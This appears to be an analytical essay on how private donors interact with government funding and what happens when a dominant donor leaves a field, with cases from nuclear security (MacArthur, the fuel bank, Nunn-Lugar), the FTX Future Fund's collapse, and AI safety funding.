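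Governments had begun to spend larger sums by 2023, when Britain announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models. The US National Science Foundation planned to spend $20 million on AI safety research over two years, but $5 million of this came from Open Philanthropy. Grants made before 2023 therefore meet the test that no government would have paid in time more easily than similar grants do now.

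Good Ventures also declines some projects that Coefficient Giving considers excellent. Coefficient cites certain conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy but may not suit Good Ventures. These groups need a different funder of last resort.

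## Does private money draw governments in or let them stay out?

Suppose a government wants 100 units of protection against some disaster and intends to pay for all of them. If a donor supplies 20, the government can cut its own share to 80. The public still gets 100 units, and the donor has in effect given money to the treasury. This is complete crowding out. Crowding in occurs when one payer's contribution causes another to give more.

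The example assumes that the government wants exactly 100 units of protection. A government might instead treat the gift as extra income and spend a little of it on more protection. If it usually spends a tenth of any extra income that way, it will respond to the donor's 20 units by cutting its own spending by 18, and the total will rise only from 100 to 102.

### How a gift can change nothing

The theory grew out of a proof about private givers in Warr's *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income* (1983). Suppose Ann and Ben have $100 each, and each gives $30 towards a flood wall and keeps $70. If $10 then moves from Ann to Ben, Ann will cut her gift to $20 and Ben will raise his to $40. Both still keep $70, and the wall still gets $60.

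Warr proved this by adding up the givers' budgets. Each giver's private spending depends only on prices and on the size of the wall, whoever paid for it. The sum of the budgets is therefore:

Y − qg = C(g)

Here Y is the givers' total income, q is the price of a unit of wall, g is the number of units, and C(g) is what the givers together spend on themselves when the wall has g units. The givers' incomes enter the equation only as a total, so moving money between givers leaves g unchanged, even if their tastes differ.

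Taxes can have the same effect. If the government takes $10 each from Ann and Ben and spends the $20 on the wall, they can each cut their gifts by $10. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, extended Warr's result and analysed how far government provision displaces private giving. Economists have also applied the model to countries' contributions to military alliances, as Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020) note in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*. In principle, a ministry can free-ride on a foundation as Ben can on Ann.

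The result needs strict assumptions:

- Payers care about the total and about what they have left, but not about who paid.
- Everyone affected pays something both before and after the change.
- They are paying for only one public good.
- They know what the others give and can adjust in time.

A funder of last resort usually pays for work that the government isn't funding at all. A government that spends nothing on asteroid telescopes has nothing to cut, so a gift of 20 units raises total spending by the full 20. A gift also adds its full amount when officials lack the legal authority to spend, as the State Department said was the case with the waste at Vinca.

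A gift can also change what a government wants by showing that something is possible. In the late 1980s the MacArthur Foundation paid for American scientists and environmentalists to take measurements aboard a Soviet warship carrying cruise missiles. John Holdren, a MacArthur board member at the time, later called the trip a landmark in weapons monitoring and said, "I don't think anyone else would have funded it" (MacArthur Foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World*). Holdren was an insider, but officials might understandably have doubted that the Soviet navy would agree until it did.

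Private money can still crowd out government funding when public spending is zero. A government that would have started paying in five years may wait ten if a donor is already funding the work. For catastrophic risks, such a delay is a more realistic worry than a cut to an existing budget.

### Donors who value giving itself

Ann may not see the government's $10 as a replacement for her own. *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (Andreoni 1990) models this possibility by assuming that people give partly to feel a "warm glow", or because of guilt or social pressure. Someone who values the act of giving will cut her gift by less than the government adds, so crowding out is only partial.

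Researchers dispute how much the warm glow matters. Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2014) argued in *Why Do People Give?* that the usual laboratory test could not measure its strength, because the theory predicts that crowding out varies with how much others give. In their experiment, the warm glow was weak and most giving came from concern for the result.

The version of the theory without a warm glow implies that the fraction of people who give should shrink towards zero as the population grows. Andreoni pointed out that this cannot describe a charity like the American Red Cross. It's a much better description of AI safety, where one couple provides more than half the money.

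Coefficient Giving also prefers neglected causes, so it intends to give less where others give more. Government funding should therefore crowd out its money unusually easily. This isn't necessarily bad, since Coefficient can spend the money elsewhere. Governments may have a warm glow of their own, because ministers get more credit for a programme they fund than for one a foundation runs. If so, they'll be less ready to leave the work to donors than the simple model implies.

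### What charities' accounts reveal

Most empirical studies ask whether government grants reduce private gifts. Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, used the tax returns of 8,062 American charities from 1985 to 2002, most of which provided social services such as housing, food or help with finding work. The average charity received $787,000 in donations and $905,000 in government grants, and spent $91,000 on fundraising.

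The same events can raise both government grants and private donations. After a hurricane, donors and governments both give more to relief charities, which makes it look as though one causes the other. Andreoni and Payne therefore looked for changes in grants that came from outside factors unrelated to a charity's appeal to donors.

A $1,000 grant reduced donations by an estimated $727, because charities cut back on fundraising. They spent $137 less on it, which cost them $772 in donations. Donors would have given $45 more if fundraising had stayed the same. After counting the saving on fundraising, a charity was $410 better off. The share of crowding out explained by reduced fundraising varied with the types of charity included, but it was always at least 70%.

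*Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* (Andreoni, 2019) summarises later work, which gave mixed results. Among more than 13,000 Canadian charities, crowding out was close to 100%, again mostly due to fundraising. In Britain, Andreoni, Payne and Sarah Smith studied more than 5,000 applications for large grants from National Lottery money. A panel scored the applications but did not always fund the higher scorer, so the researchers could compare charities with similar scores that did and didn't get a grant. The grants raised charities' total income, with effects lasting well beyond the year of the award. Charities with incomes below £1 million showed the clearest signs of crowding in.

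The question for a funder of last resort is whether private gifts reduce government grants. Heutel (2012), in *Crowding Out and Crowding In of Private Donations and Government Grants*, tested both this effect and the reverse with a large set of American tax returns. He found no evidence that private donations affected government grants. Unlike Andreoni and Payne, he also found that government grants increased private donations, especially to younger charities. He attributes this to donors knowing little about a young charity and taking a grant as a sign of quality.

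Donors to catastrophic-risk work may still have reason to worry, despite Heutel's result. He found no evidence of an effect, which is weaker than showing that there isn't one. His data also track only money going to the same charity. If a foundation's telescope campaign led NASA to put off building its own telescope, the delay would not appear on any charity's tax return.

Andreoni and Payne's sample has a similar limit. They dropped charities that never received a government grant, because they were studying how charities respond to grants. A funder of last resort pays for work that no government funds, so their estimate of 73% is weak evidence about that work.

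Two of the mechanisms probably carry over. A new research group may find it easier to get public money after a careful donor has backed it, just as the young charities in Heutel's study found it easier to attract donors. And a group with a generous private donor may put less effort into applying for government grants or lobbying for a public programme, just as charities with grants put less effort into fundraising. The first effect would increase public funding and the second would reduce it, but nobody has measured the size of either in nuclear security, biosecurity or AI safety.

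### Four ways to bring governments in

There are no good statistics, so the best evidence comes from individual cases. Donors have brought governments in by offering money on the condition that governments also pay, by paying early for slow parts of a project, by developing ideas before a law was passed, and by supplying people and methods. The table gives one case of each.

| Method | Case | Private money | Initial public money |
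|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional match | International nuclear fuel bank | $50m | About $100m |
| Early payment | Rubin Observatory | $30m for mirrors | About $640m |
| Ideas before a law | Nunn-Lugar programme | Research grants | Up to $400m |
| People and methods | Government AI institutes | Research and training grants | £100m in Britain, about $10m in the US |

The public sums are not a return on the private ones, because governments might have spent some or all of the money anyway.

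### A match for the nuclear fuel bank

Most nuclear power stations run on low-enriched uranium, which can't be used in a bomb. But an enrichment plant that makes this fuel can also make bomb material. An international fuel reserve gives countries a backup supply if their suppliers cut them off, so they have one less reason to build their own plant.

In March 2005 Sam Nunn called the investor Warren Buffett from Vienna to ask him to back a uranium reserve. According to BuzzFeed News' *The World's First Uranium Bank Is Getting Ready For Withdrawals*, Buffett agreed on condition that the rest of the world put up two dollars for each of his. NTI announced the $50 million offer in September 2006. Within two years, governments had to contribute $100 million and the IAEA had to approve the reserve. According to NTI's *Sam Nunn Applauds EU Contribution to IAEA Fuel Bank*, the agency and its members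 would decide everything else, including where to put the uranium and who could use it.

By December 2008 the United States had promised about $50 million, the European Union €25 million, the United Arab Emirates $10 million and Norway $5 million, according to the American agency responsible for nuclear weapons (NNSA 2008). These pledges totalled about $97 million. Kuwait's $10 million took the total past the threshold in 2009, as NTI's *Warren E. Buffett* reports. The IAEA's board approved the bank in December 2010, and the first uranium reached the bank's store in Kazakhstan in 2019.

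The match made the last contributions very attractive, because governments were only about $3 million short of unlocking $50 million when Kuwait pledged. The United States had much less leverage when it promised its share, because other countries might not have followed. Buffett's money still reduced the risk. Andreoni notes that fundraisers for large projects typically try to secure about 30% of the total from a few big donors before they go public. NTI's $50 million was a third of the $150 million target. B612 never found a lead gift like that for Sentinel.

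The effect of the condition itself is less clear. Governments missed the two-year deadline, and NTI sensibly kept the offer open, but governments that expect an extension have less reason to meet a deadline. The United States had announced its own fuel reserve in 2005, so it was already sympathetic to the idea. The offer is more likely to have drawn in the smaller contributors, which had no similar plans and made their pledges after it. That is an inference from timing, though, and the best-known account of the negotiations comes from Nunn, who ran NTI.

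The bank did end up with mostly public money. NTI gave a third of the $150 million in contributions that the IAEA lists, which was enough to set up the bank and run it for at least 20 years. A conditional offer like this also protects the donor, because Buffett could have kept his $50 million if governments had refused.

### Mirrors before the telescope

A donor who pays early has no such protection. In January 2008 the software developer Charles Simonyi and his wife Lisa gave $20 million, and Bill Gates gave $10 million, to what is now the Rubin Observatory. The money helped pay for the telescope's mirrors, including one 8.4 metres across that took years to cast, cool and polish. The US government had not yet agreed to build the telescope. If it had refused, the project would have been left with expensive mirrors and no government money to build the rest.

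In 2010, astronomers ranked the observatory first among large ground-based projects. The National Science Foundation approved construction in 2014, at a cost of up to $473 million, and the Department of Energy paid another $168 million for the camera. The private gifts for the mirrors were less than 5% of the total.

The gifts mainly saved time on the mirrors. They probably also made the project look more credible, because reviewers could see that engineers were already solving one of the hardest manufacturing problems. It is hard to argue that the gifts decided whether the telescope was built, since the astronomers had strong scientific reasons for their ranking and the government weighed many other things.

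The gifts may not have saved the observatory much time. The main mirror took about seven years, from 2008 to early 2015. If work had begun only when the government approved construction in 2014, the mirror might have been ready in 2021. The observatory released its first images in June 2025, after a pandemic and other delays, so a later mirror might still have arrived in time. But nobody could have known about those delays in 2008, and the original schedule had little room for a mirror that wasn't ready until 2021, so the gifts were a reasonable bet.

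Donors can use this method only if a project has a part that is slow to make, fairly cheap, and useful once the government pays for the rest. Sentinel had no such part that B612 could afford. The method also doesn't work well if the government has no real interest in the project, because the donor then owns a component without a telescope to use it in.

### Ideas before Nunn-Lugar

The Soviet Union was falling apart in 1991, with tens of thousands of nuclear weapons on its territory. That autumn Nunn and Les Aspin, who chaired the armed services committees in the Senate and House, proposed using up to $1 billion of the defence budget to help the Soviets. They withdrew the plan in November because many members of Congress saw it as foreign aid to an enemy.

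Meanwhile, a Harvard group led by the physicist Ashton Carter had been studying what could happen to the weapons, with money from the Carnegie Corporation, a New York foundation. On 19 November, Carter and several colleagues briefed Nunn and Richard Lugar on their findings. Within a week the Senate voted 86 to 8 for a narrower programme to secure and dismantle weapons, with up to $400 million from the defence budget.

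Few such cases show an idea turning into a law more clearly. The senators heard about the Harvard study days before the vote, and it gave them a better argument for the money. Paying to dismantle a missile aimed at America is much easier to defend as military spending than general help for the Soviet economy. But Nunn already wanted to act. He had visited Moscow just after the failed coup in August and come back worried about who controlled the weapons. The Soviet collapse would have kept the issue before Congress even without the report. Carnegie's money may have improved the programme's design and sped it up, but it probably didn't create the political will behind it.

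MacArthur also claims a share of the credit, attributing "many ideas behind" the law to its grantees in its own history. Kennette Benedict, who ran its peace programme for much of this period, links the law to a fall in the number of nuclear warheads from 68,000 to about 12,700. This greatly overstates the law's effect, because arms-control treaties and the end of the Cold War account for much of the fall, and the United States retired thousands of its own weapons. The Nunn-Lugar programme's own tally was about 7,600 warheads deactivated, roughly a seventh of the reduction.

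The research nonetheless cost far less than the government programme it informed. MacArthur spent roughly $550 million on nearly 2,000 nuclear grants over four decades, an average of about $275,000 each. Most such grants will never have an effect on the scale of Nunn-Lugar, but a foundation has to fund many policy ideas before it knows which crisis will make one useful.

### Staff and tests for government AI institutes

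Private groups had begun testing advanced AI models before the British and American governments set up institutes that do the same. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, building on a taskforce that had received £100 million that year, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The American institute opened soon after the British one and is now the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

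Some of the American institute's people and methods came directly from work that donors had funded. Paul Christiano, who became its head of AI safety in 2024, had founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that received grants from Open Philanthropy. Later that year the institute tested an Anthropic model using Cybench and LAB-Bench, the hacking and biology tests that Open Philanthropy had helped pay for. The institute named the tests in its results, which is firmer evidence of influence than most donors can offer. It is still unclear how much worse the institute's work would have been without them, since Anthropic and OpenAI had their own tests and a government with enough money could have commissioned others.

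The British institute has also become a donor. In 2025 it announced the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for research on making AI systems behave as intended. Schmidt Sciences was among the contributors. Public money is now reaching the kind of research that Coefficient used to fund almost alone, though the fund is only about an eighth of the $160 million that Coefficient gave to Resolution.

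Congress provided up to $10 million for the American institute in its first year, less than a tenth of the British taskforce's initial funding. By 2025 the British institute had more than 100 technical staff, far more than the American one. Budgets and headcounts may have changed a lot since, but the early gap helps explain why the British institute could develop many of its own tests.

Berger told Smith that the government institutes have "had a hard time keeping and retaining staff", but he gave no figures. The claim is plausible, since AI companies can pay a good researcher several times a civil-service salary. The American institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after the change of president, though directors often leave when governments change. Britain recruited more than 100 specialists in about two years, including senior people from OpenAI and Google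 DeepMind, but that doesn't show how well it keeps them. Testing the claim would require comparing the share of technical staff who leave the institutes each year with the share who leave AI companies, where people also change jobs often.

Philanthropy can train experts for the state, as Berger hopes, but it can also hire them away. Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist of the British institute before he led Resolution. He may have wanted to leave anyway, and he may do more good at Resolution, but Coefficient's money helped create a large and attractive employer for the people government institutes need. Economists usually study crowding out in terms of money, but in a field with few experts it may happen through hiring instead.

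### How to tell whether donors caused a delay

Donors tend to choose work that governments neglect, so across many causes, large private gifts will coincide with low public spending even if the gifts have no effect on governments. This bias is the reverse of the one that a hurricane creates, and it makes philanthropy look more harmful than it is. The fact that governments spend little on AI safety, where Coefficient spends a lot, does not show that Coefficient is the reason.

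Crowding out would be hard to deny if an agency had prepared a budget request and then dropped it, and a memo from the time gave the private project as the reason. Minutes or sworn testimony could serve the same purpose. Mark Sykes's claim that Sentinel held back what became NEO Surveyor has no such support.

Timing can help show whether private money let a government stay out, if the pattern is specific enough. Suppose a government's plan is progressing normally, stalls when a donor announces a rival project, and resumes soon after that project fails. One such case might be a coincidence, but the same sequence in several countries or agencies would be hard to dismiss. If officials had neither money nor legal authority during the pause, though, the donor probably didn't stop them.

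The lottery study suggests a way to measure the effect. A large foundation could keep its scores for every proposal, and researchers could compare how much government money went to projects that narrowly won a grant and to those that narrowly missed one over the next ten years. If the winners received less, the grants probably crowded out public money, and if they received more, the grants probably drew governments in.

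Such a study would still miss cases where a donor's presence discourages a government from starting its own programme, because this would affect winners and losers alike. Researchers would need to compare whole countries or problems to detect this effect, but there are too few large donors and catastrophic risks for the statistics to be convincing. For a one-off project like an asteroid telescope, historians with access to the agency's files may do better than economists.

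## What happens to a field when its main donor leaves?

A donor can leave a field before any government is ready to take over. The MacArthur Foundation told its nuclear grantees in February 2021 that it was leaving the field, but kept supporting many of them for almost three more years. The FTX Future Fund, which paid for work on AI safety and pandemics, stopped within days in November 2022, and some of its grantees later had to give money back. MacArthur's planned exit was far easier on its grantees, but many still didn't find another funder.

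### Why MacArthur left

The MacArthur Foundation had run a nuclear programme since 1984. Its *Nuclear Challenges* gives figures of $460 million over three decades, $100 million from 2015 to 2020, and $30 million in closing grants, which add up to a little more than the foundation's usual total of $550 million.

From 2015 the nuclear work was one of the MacArthur Foundation's "Big Bets", time-limited programmes with very ambitious goals. It aimed to end the production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium that could be used in weapons, and to eliminate the world's stockpiles. MacArthur hoped for a more stable system of nuclear treaties and norms by 2025 and a negotiated agreement on the materials by 2030.

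The foundation hired a consulting firm, ORS Impact, to check whether this was working. *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis* (Gienapp, Chew and colleagues, 2020) covers 228 grants worth $100.8 million to 88 organisations. It uses interviews, surveys, grant reports and an analysis of what members of Congress said and did about nuclear weapons to assess whether each step in MacArthur's plan was leading to the next.

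Grantees had made progress on the early steps. They had produced credible policy proposals, kept rival governments talking and contributed to some national decisions, such as the closure of a plutonium facility in South Carolina. But this work was not making the treaty system more stable. The United States had left the nuclear deal with Iran and two arms-control treaties, and talks on banning the production of weapons material had stalled. The evaluators concluded that there was "not a clear line of sight" to the goals for 2025 or 2030.

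The evaluators could not tell how much of the trouble came from world politics and how much from weaknesses in the MacArthur Foundation's plan. They suggested changes to the plan and listed several openings for further work. The foundation warned readers not to treat the evaluation as a verdict on the wider nuclear field or on its grantees. The evaluation was a good reason to drop the goal, but it didn't show that the foundation should stop funding nuclear work.

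The MacArthur Foundation's leaders decided at the end of 2020 to end its Nuclear Challenges Big Bet, according to the foundation's *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls*. They have since pointed out that Big Bets were always meant to end, but the foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) acknowledges in a footnote that this one ended earlier than planned.

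A change of leadership probably mattered too. John Palfrey became president in 2019, and Emma Belcher, who had led the nuclear programme, left in 2020 to run the Ploughshares Fund, a smaller nuclear funder. The programme lost its most obvious defender in the year the foundation decided its future. This is an inference from the dates. Palfrey's own explanation, in Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding*, is that a foundation that never ends programmes cannot change with the times or support different grantees.

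Grantees were baffled that MacArthur did not choose a more realistic goal. The Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* called this "puzzling", since the foundation's other nuclear work had produced results. Michael Krepon, who co-founded another grantee, the Stimson Center, objected to testing nuclear work against one big target. In *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, he argued that large problems need constant management, and that each year without a nuclear disaster is a success for the donors who help to prevent one.

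But no nuclear programme could fail by Krepon's standard as long as the world survived. MacArthur's standard was too hard to meet. Experts had been trying to end the production of weapons material since the 1960s, and no one should have expected MacArthur's grants of about $18 million a year to produce a global agreement by 2030. Missing that target was therefore weak evidence of whether the grants were worthwhile.

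### How large was the gap?

Estimates of what the field lost range from about a tenth to a half of its private funding. The most detailed is in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (2022) by Alexandra Toma, then head of the Peace and Security Funders Group, an association of donors. Toma put private funding for nuclear issues at about $47 million a year between 2014 and 2020. MacArthur gave about $15 million of that, so its departure would remove almost a third of the total.

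Toma's headline figure for the gap was much smaller, about $5 million a year, because she subtracted the $10 million a year that Longview Philanthropy expected to give through a new nuclear programme. She expected little change before 2024, because MacArthur's closing grants would come to about $10 million a year.

Others in the field have said that the exit roughly halved private funding. MacArthur reportedly estimated its own share at about 45%, at least for civil-society groups, which excludes some of the work in Toma's total. The share also depends on the year chosen. The Manifold forecasting question *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues* lists yearly totals that appear to come from the database Toma used. The total for 2020 is only $33.5 million, and $15 million is 45% of that.

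| What the estimate compares | Calculation ($m) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| MacArthur's average with the field's average, 2014–2020 | 15 ÷ 47 | 32% |
| MacArthur's average with the field's total in 2020 | 15 ÷ 33.5 | 45% |
| The gap left after Longview's expected grants with the field's average | 5 ÷ 47 | 11% |

The estimates conflict less than they seem to because they measure different things. The best estimate is that MacArthur withdrew about a third of the field's funding, while Toma forecast a loss of about a tenth after other funders had replaced some of the money.

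The yearly totals also suggest that MacArthur's exit was not the field's only problem. Recorded funding fell from $83.7 million in 2018 to $33.5 million in 2020, before MacArthur announced its exit. That drop of about $50 million is more than three times MacArthur's average annual giving. Some of the drop may not be real, because donors often report grants late and totals for the most recent years in such databases tend to be too low. But other donors' budgets must also have fluctuated considerably.

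Toma was highly confident that MacArthur's exit would cause a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain", even though the net gap was only $5 million. Both can be true if the new money goes to different people. Longview could replace two-thirds of MacArthur's dollars without bringing back a single analyst who had lost a job. MacArthur's money was also unusually useful to grantees because much of it came in large, multiyear grants that could pay for rent and salaries. But Toma was writing to attract new donors, and a fund looking for opportunities to give had partly paid for the report, so she had some reason to stress the danger.

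The loss varied widely among grantees. The Arms Control Association had 11.5 full-time staff and a budget of $1.6 million, of which MacArthur provided $400,000, or a quarter. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation told Inside Philanthropy that it was "very stable" and would adjust. Toma found that MacArthur had supported several organisations with few other major donors, and these were in the most danger.

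### What the closing grants bought

MacArthur spent about $30 million on closing grants, which it called a "capstone". About $26 million of this went to four aims that the evaluators assessed:

| Aim | Money ($m) | Grantees | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring new people and organisations into the field | 5.5 | 13 | Mixed |
| Challenge the theory of nuclear deterrence | 4.3 | 5 | Some |
| Limit the security risks of expanding nuclear power | 3.1 | 5 | Some |
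| Preserve core organisations | 12.8 | 10 | Good |

ORS Impact again did the evaluation. Between December 2022 and July 2024 it held 62 interviews, 32 with grantees and 30 with outside experts and funders. It also read grant reports and counted publications and events. It rated progress on a four-step scale of none, "some", "mixed" and "good".

The "good" rating for preserving core organisations is generous. All ten had tried to raise money, but just under half had found any replacement for MacArthur's grants, and the evaluators counted any amount as a success. Most of the ten were worried about keeping up their current work. A couple thought their organisation or the whole field was in crisis, and another couple felt confident.

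The interviews also ended only seven months after the programme did, when some grantees were still spending their last grants, so an organisation that ran out of money in 2025 would not appear as a failure. The grantees knew that MacArthur had commissioned the study and might fund them again, so they may have been polite about how it left. Their praise for the flexible grants and long notice is believable, but it is weaker evidence than their accounts of how little new money they had found.

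MacArthur had spent $5.5 million on bringing new and more diverse people into the field, but a few grantees told the evaluators that women and people of colour who had recently joined were the first to leave, because of scarce funding and poor working conditions. Newcomers usually have the least secure jobs, so a funder that recruits people as it leaves a field may be bringing them into jobs they will soon lose.

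MacArthur staff concluded that a foundation should plan the end of a programme at the beginning and communicate it clearly. People in the nuclear field could already have learned this from the Hewlett Foundation's nuclear programme. It ran from 2008 to 2014, and Hewlett did not set an end date at the outset, according to ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015).

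### Who pays for nuclear work now?

Carnegie Corporation of New York, which has funded nuclear work since the early 1980s, now describes itself as the field's largest private funder. It had given about $180 million to reduce nuclear dangers by January 2026, according to its *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded by Carnegie Corporation* (2026). MacArthur gave about three times as much over roughly the same period.

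In April 2025 Carnegie organised a consortium with Longview, Founders Pledge, PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor. The members initially pledged up to $10.2 million, including up to $4 million over two years from Carnegie (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced by Carnegie Corporation*, 2025). Toma had expected about that total every year from Longview alone. Longview also makes nuclear grants outside the consortium, but the comparison suggests her forecast of a $5 million gap was too optimistic.

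Recent grants are easy to count twice. In January 2026 Carnegie announced $8.2 million for 20 organisations, and the consortium announced $5.44 million for 12 projects. Eight of the consortium's projects are also in Carnegie's total, so the combined total is about $10.7 million. Adding the grants in Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded by Carnegie Corporation* (2025) brings it to almost $14 million in about four months.

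This is less than MacArthur used to give in an average year. The total leaves out Ploughshares and other funders, as well as grants made later in 2026. But Carnegie was already a large funder before MacArthur left, so a large part of this money doesn't replace MacArthur's.

Applicants still want far more money than donors are offering. The consortium received nearly 500 applications in its first round and funded 12. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*, the promising proposals alone requested more than $68 million, of which the consortium could fund about 8%. Longview uses this figure to attract donors, and some of the rejected projects may have found money elsewhere. Even so, a lack of ideas is probably not why the field shrank.

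Several of MacArthur's former grantees are among the winners. Harvard received $600,000, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank separate from the foundation, received $500,000, and the Council on Strategic Risks received $350,000. Others had a harder time. In 2023 N Square, a group that tried to bring new kinds of people into nuclear work, reported that funding was tight and that it was reconsidering its future.

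### Can an exit do a field good?

Toma thought MacArthur's departure might also be an opportunity. Some funders, she wrote, keep a favourite organisation on "philanthropic life-support" out of loyalty, habit or pride, giving it enough to survive but not enough to do its work well. If a big donor leaves, weak organisations may finally merge or close, and the remaining donors have to think harder about what they are paying for.

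The nuclear field had some of these symptoms. The evaluators of the closing grants found that the same people had led it for decades and that newcomers struggled to establish themselves. The field had also done little to win public support. Some grantees told the evaluators that a shake-up could be what it needed.

Later events give this argument only modest support. The new consortium has backed some unfamiliar projects, such as research into whether inspectors could detect a nuclear warhead in orbit. Its members decide on grants separately, but it offers matching money for proposals that several of them support, according to Open Nuclear Network's *PAX sapiens joins new philanthropic consortium to reduce nuclear risks*. That arrangement might not exist if MacArthur had stayed.

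When money runs short, the first organisations to close are those with the smallest reserves and the fewest other donors, rather than the weakest. These are often the youngest. Carnegie's list from January 2026 includes Princeton, Harvard, the National Academy of Sciences and the American branch of Pugwash, a scientists' movement from the 1950s. These may all be excellent choices, but they don't suggest that a new generation is taking over. A donor that wants to renew a field could do so more reliably by staying and funding different people.

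### A donor that vanished

The FTX Future Fund operated for about nine months. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched it with several colleagues in February 2022 to improve humanity's long-term prospects. It planned to give at least $100 million that year, and possibly up to $1 billion. A fund of that size would have made a large difference in nuclear security, which struggled to raise $47 million a year from all private donors.

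The FTX Future Fund moved very quickly, making 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million by the end of June 2022 and committing more than $160 million by September. More than half of the 262 came through "regrantors", people the fund trusted to choose grants on its behalf. Its recipients included the Alignment Research Center, which works on AI safety, and HelixNano, a vaccine company that received $10 million for pandemic preparedness.

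In early November customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX, which could not repay them because it had misused their deposits. The Future Fund's whole team resigned on 10 November, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. The team warned grantees that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. The fund had announced commitments and not payments, so it is unclear how much of the $160 million had reached grantees by then.

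People who had left a job or signed a lease because of a promised grant no longer had the income they had counted on. Those who had already received their money might have to return it, because American bankruptcy law allows a failed company's estate to demand back some payments from the months before the collapse. The estate can also challenge gifts from at least the previous two years if the company was insolvent at the time, since the company received nothing of similar value in exchange. A grantee that had acted in good faith could still owe money it had spent on salaries.

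Effective Ventures, which housed several effective altruism charities, agreed to pay the FTX estate about $26.8 million, the largest known repayment by an affected charity. That was as much as it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The Alignment Research Center decided to return its $1.25 million because it thought the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. In 2023 the estate also sought records from the Center for AI Safety of $6.5 million in payments made the year before.

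Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the field's other major donor, invited applications from groups that had lost FTX money and covered some of the losses. But it could not take over the Future Fund's whole budget. Shares in Meta, the main source of the fortune of its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had lost more than 60% of their value in 2022. Open Philanthropy temporarily paused most new commitments in its work on long-term risks, then raised its standard for grants.

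The collapse also affected nuclear security. The Future Fund's list of grants included $15 million for Longview, whose new programme was supposed to fill most of the gap MacArthur left, to spend on nuclear weapons policy and other causes. Toma's report, published five months before the collapse, praised Bankman-Fried's understanding of political power. The new donor that nuclear security seemed to be finding was partly the one AI safety and pandemic preparedness already relied on.

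### Does varied income protect a charity?

Finding more sources of income, the natural advice to any charity after such a collapse, has had disappointing results in many studies. Hung and Hager (2019), in *The Impact of Revenue Diversification on Nonprofit Financial Health*, combined 296 estimates from 40 studies and found that charities with more varied income were in better financial health on average, but that the association was small. Another meta-analysis, by Lu, Lin and Wang (2019), looked separately at whether varied income helps charities build up resources and whether it makes them less vulnerable. It too found only small effects.

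The small average effect is weak evidence about the danger of relying on one donor, partly because of how most of these studies measure variety of income. They usually sort a charity's income into a few broad types, such as donations, government grants, fees and investment returns, then subtract the Herfindahl index of those shares, written as fractions, from one. A charity that gets half its income from donations and half from government grants therefore scores 0.5. A charity that lives entirely on donations scores zero whether the money comes from one billionaire or 10,000 households, even though losing a single donor would close only the charity funded by the billionaire.

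Having many funding sources also has drawbacks, which offset some of the safety it brings. Each government grant or foundation has its own forms, reports and deadlines, and a charity with a dozen staff may need one person just to keep up with them. Pursuing several kinds of income can also draw the charity away from the work it does best.

Different sources of funding can also shrink at the same time. A recession can reduce donations, fees and investment returns together, and the 2022 crash in technology wealth hurt both Bankman-Fried and Moskovitz. Having two donors protects a field less when their fortunes rise and fall together.

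Causation can also run the other way, since a charity may look for new kinds of income because it is in trouble. The samples consist mostly of ordinary charities in ordinary years and include few cases in which a main donor leaves, so the averages could understate how much other sources of income help when that happens.

### What makes an exit less damaging

Long notice helps grantees most when they can turn to other funders. MacArthur's grantees had almost three years to look for new funding, and the foundation helped some of them fundraise, but there were few other large donors. In a field with ten comparable funders, the same notice would probably have been enough for most grantees to replace the money. AI safety groups have reason to think about this, because Good Ventures withdrew from some of its causes in 2024.

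Closing grants can give grantees time, but they rarely provide permanent security. One MacArthur grantee proposed using its last award to endow a nuclear policy fellowship, according to the foundation's *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity*. This works for a fellowship because a fellowship costs little. An endowment that pays out 4% a year would need $10 million to replace the Arms Control Association's $400,000. That is a third of MacArthur's closing budget, so a departing donor can endow very few organisations.

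Reserves are a more realistic form of protection. With $800,000 saved, or six months' spending, the association could have covered two years without MacArthur's grant. Many foundations make it hard to save that much because they pay only for particular projects and expect grantees to spend the whole grant. Donors who plan to leave one day could let grantees save part of each grant. After a fraud like FTX's, though, a reserve built from the failed donor's money may be the first thing the bankruptcy estate asks for.

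The best protection is a second funder that already knows the field. Carnegie could judge nuclear proposals as soon as MacArthur left, and Open Philanthropy could do the same for many of the Future Fund's grantees. A donor starting from nothing would have needed months to hire staff and learn whom to trust. But the second funder also has to be large enough to fill the gap, and unaffected by whatever made the first one stop giving. If Coefficient left AI safety, the OpenAI Foundation, the next-largest funder, would have to give five times what it plans to give in 2026 to keep total funding the same.

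## What does dependence on one donor do to what a field works on and says?

A dominant donor shapes a field while it stays as well as when it leaves. Coefficient Giving, which supplied about 70% of the tracked money for AI safety in 2025, can affect the field's work and public statements in at least four ways:

- *Selection*: the donor pays for some kinds of work and not for others.
- *Anticipation*: researchers guess what the donor wants and adjust their plans, or what they say in public, to match.
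- *Reputation*: the donor avoids grants that could embarrass it or cost it political influence, even if the work is good.
- *Blind spots*: a mistake by the donor's small staff becomes a gap in the whole field.

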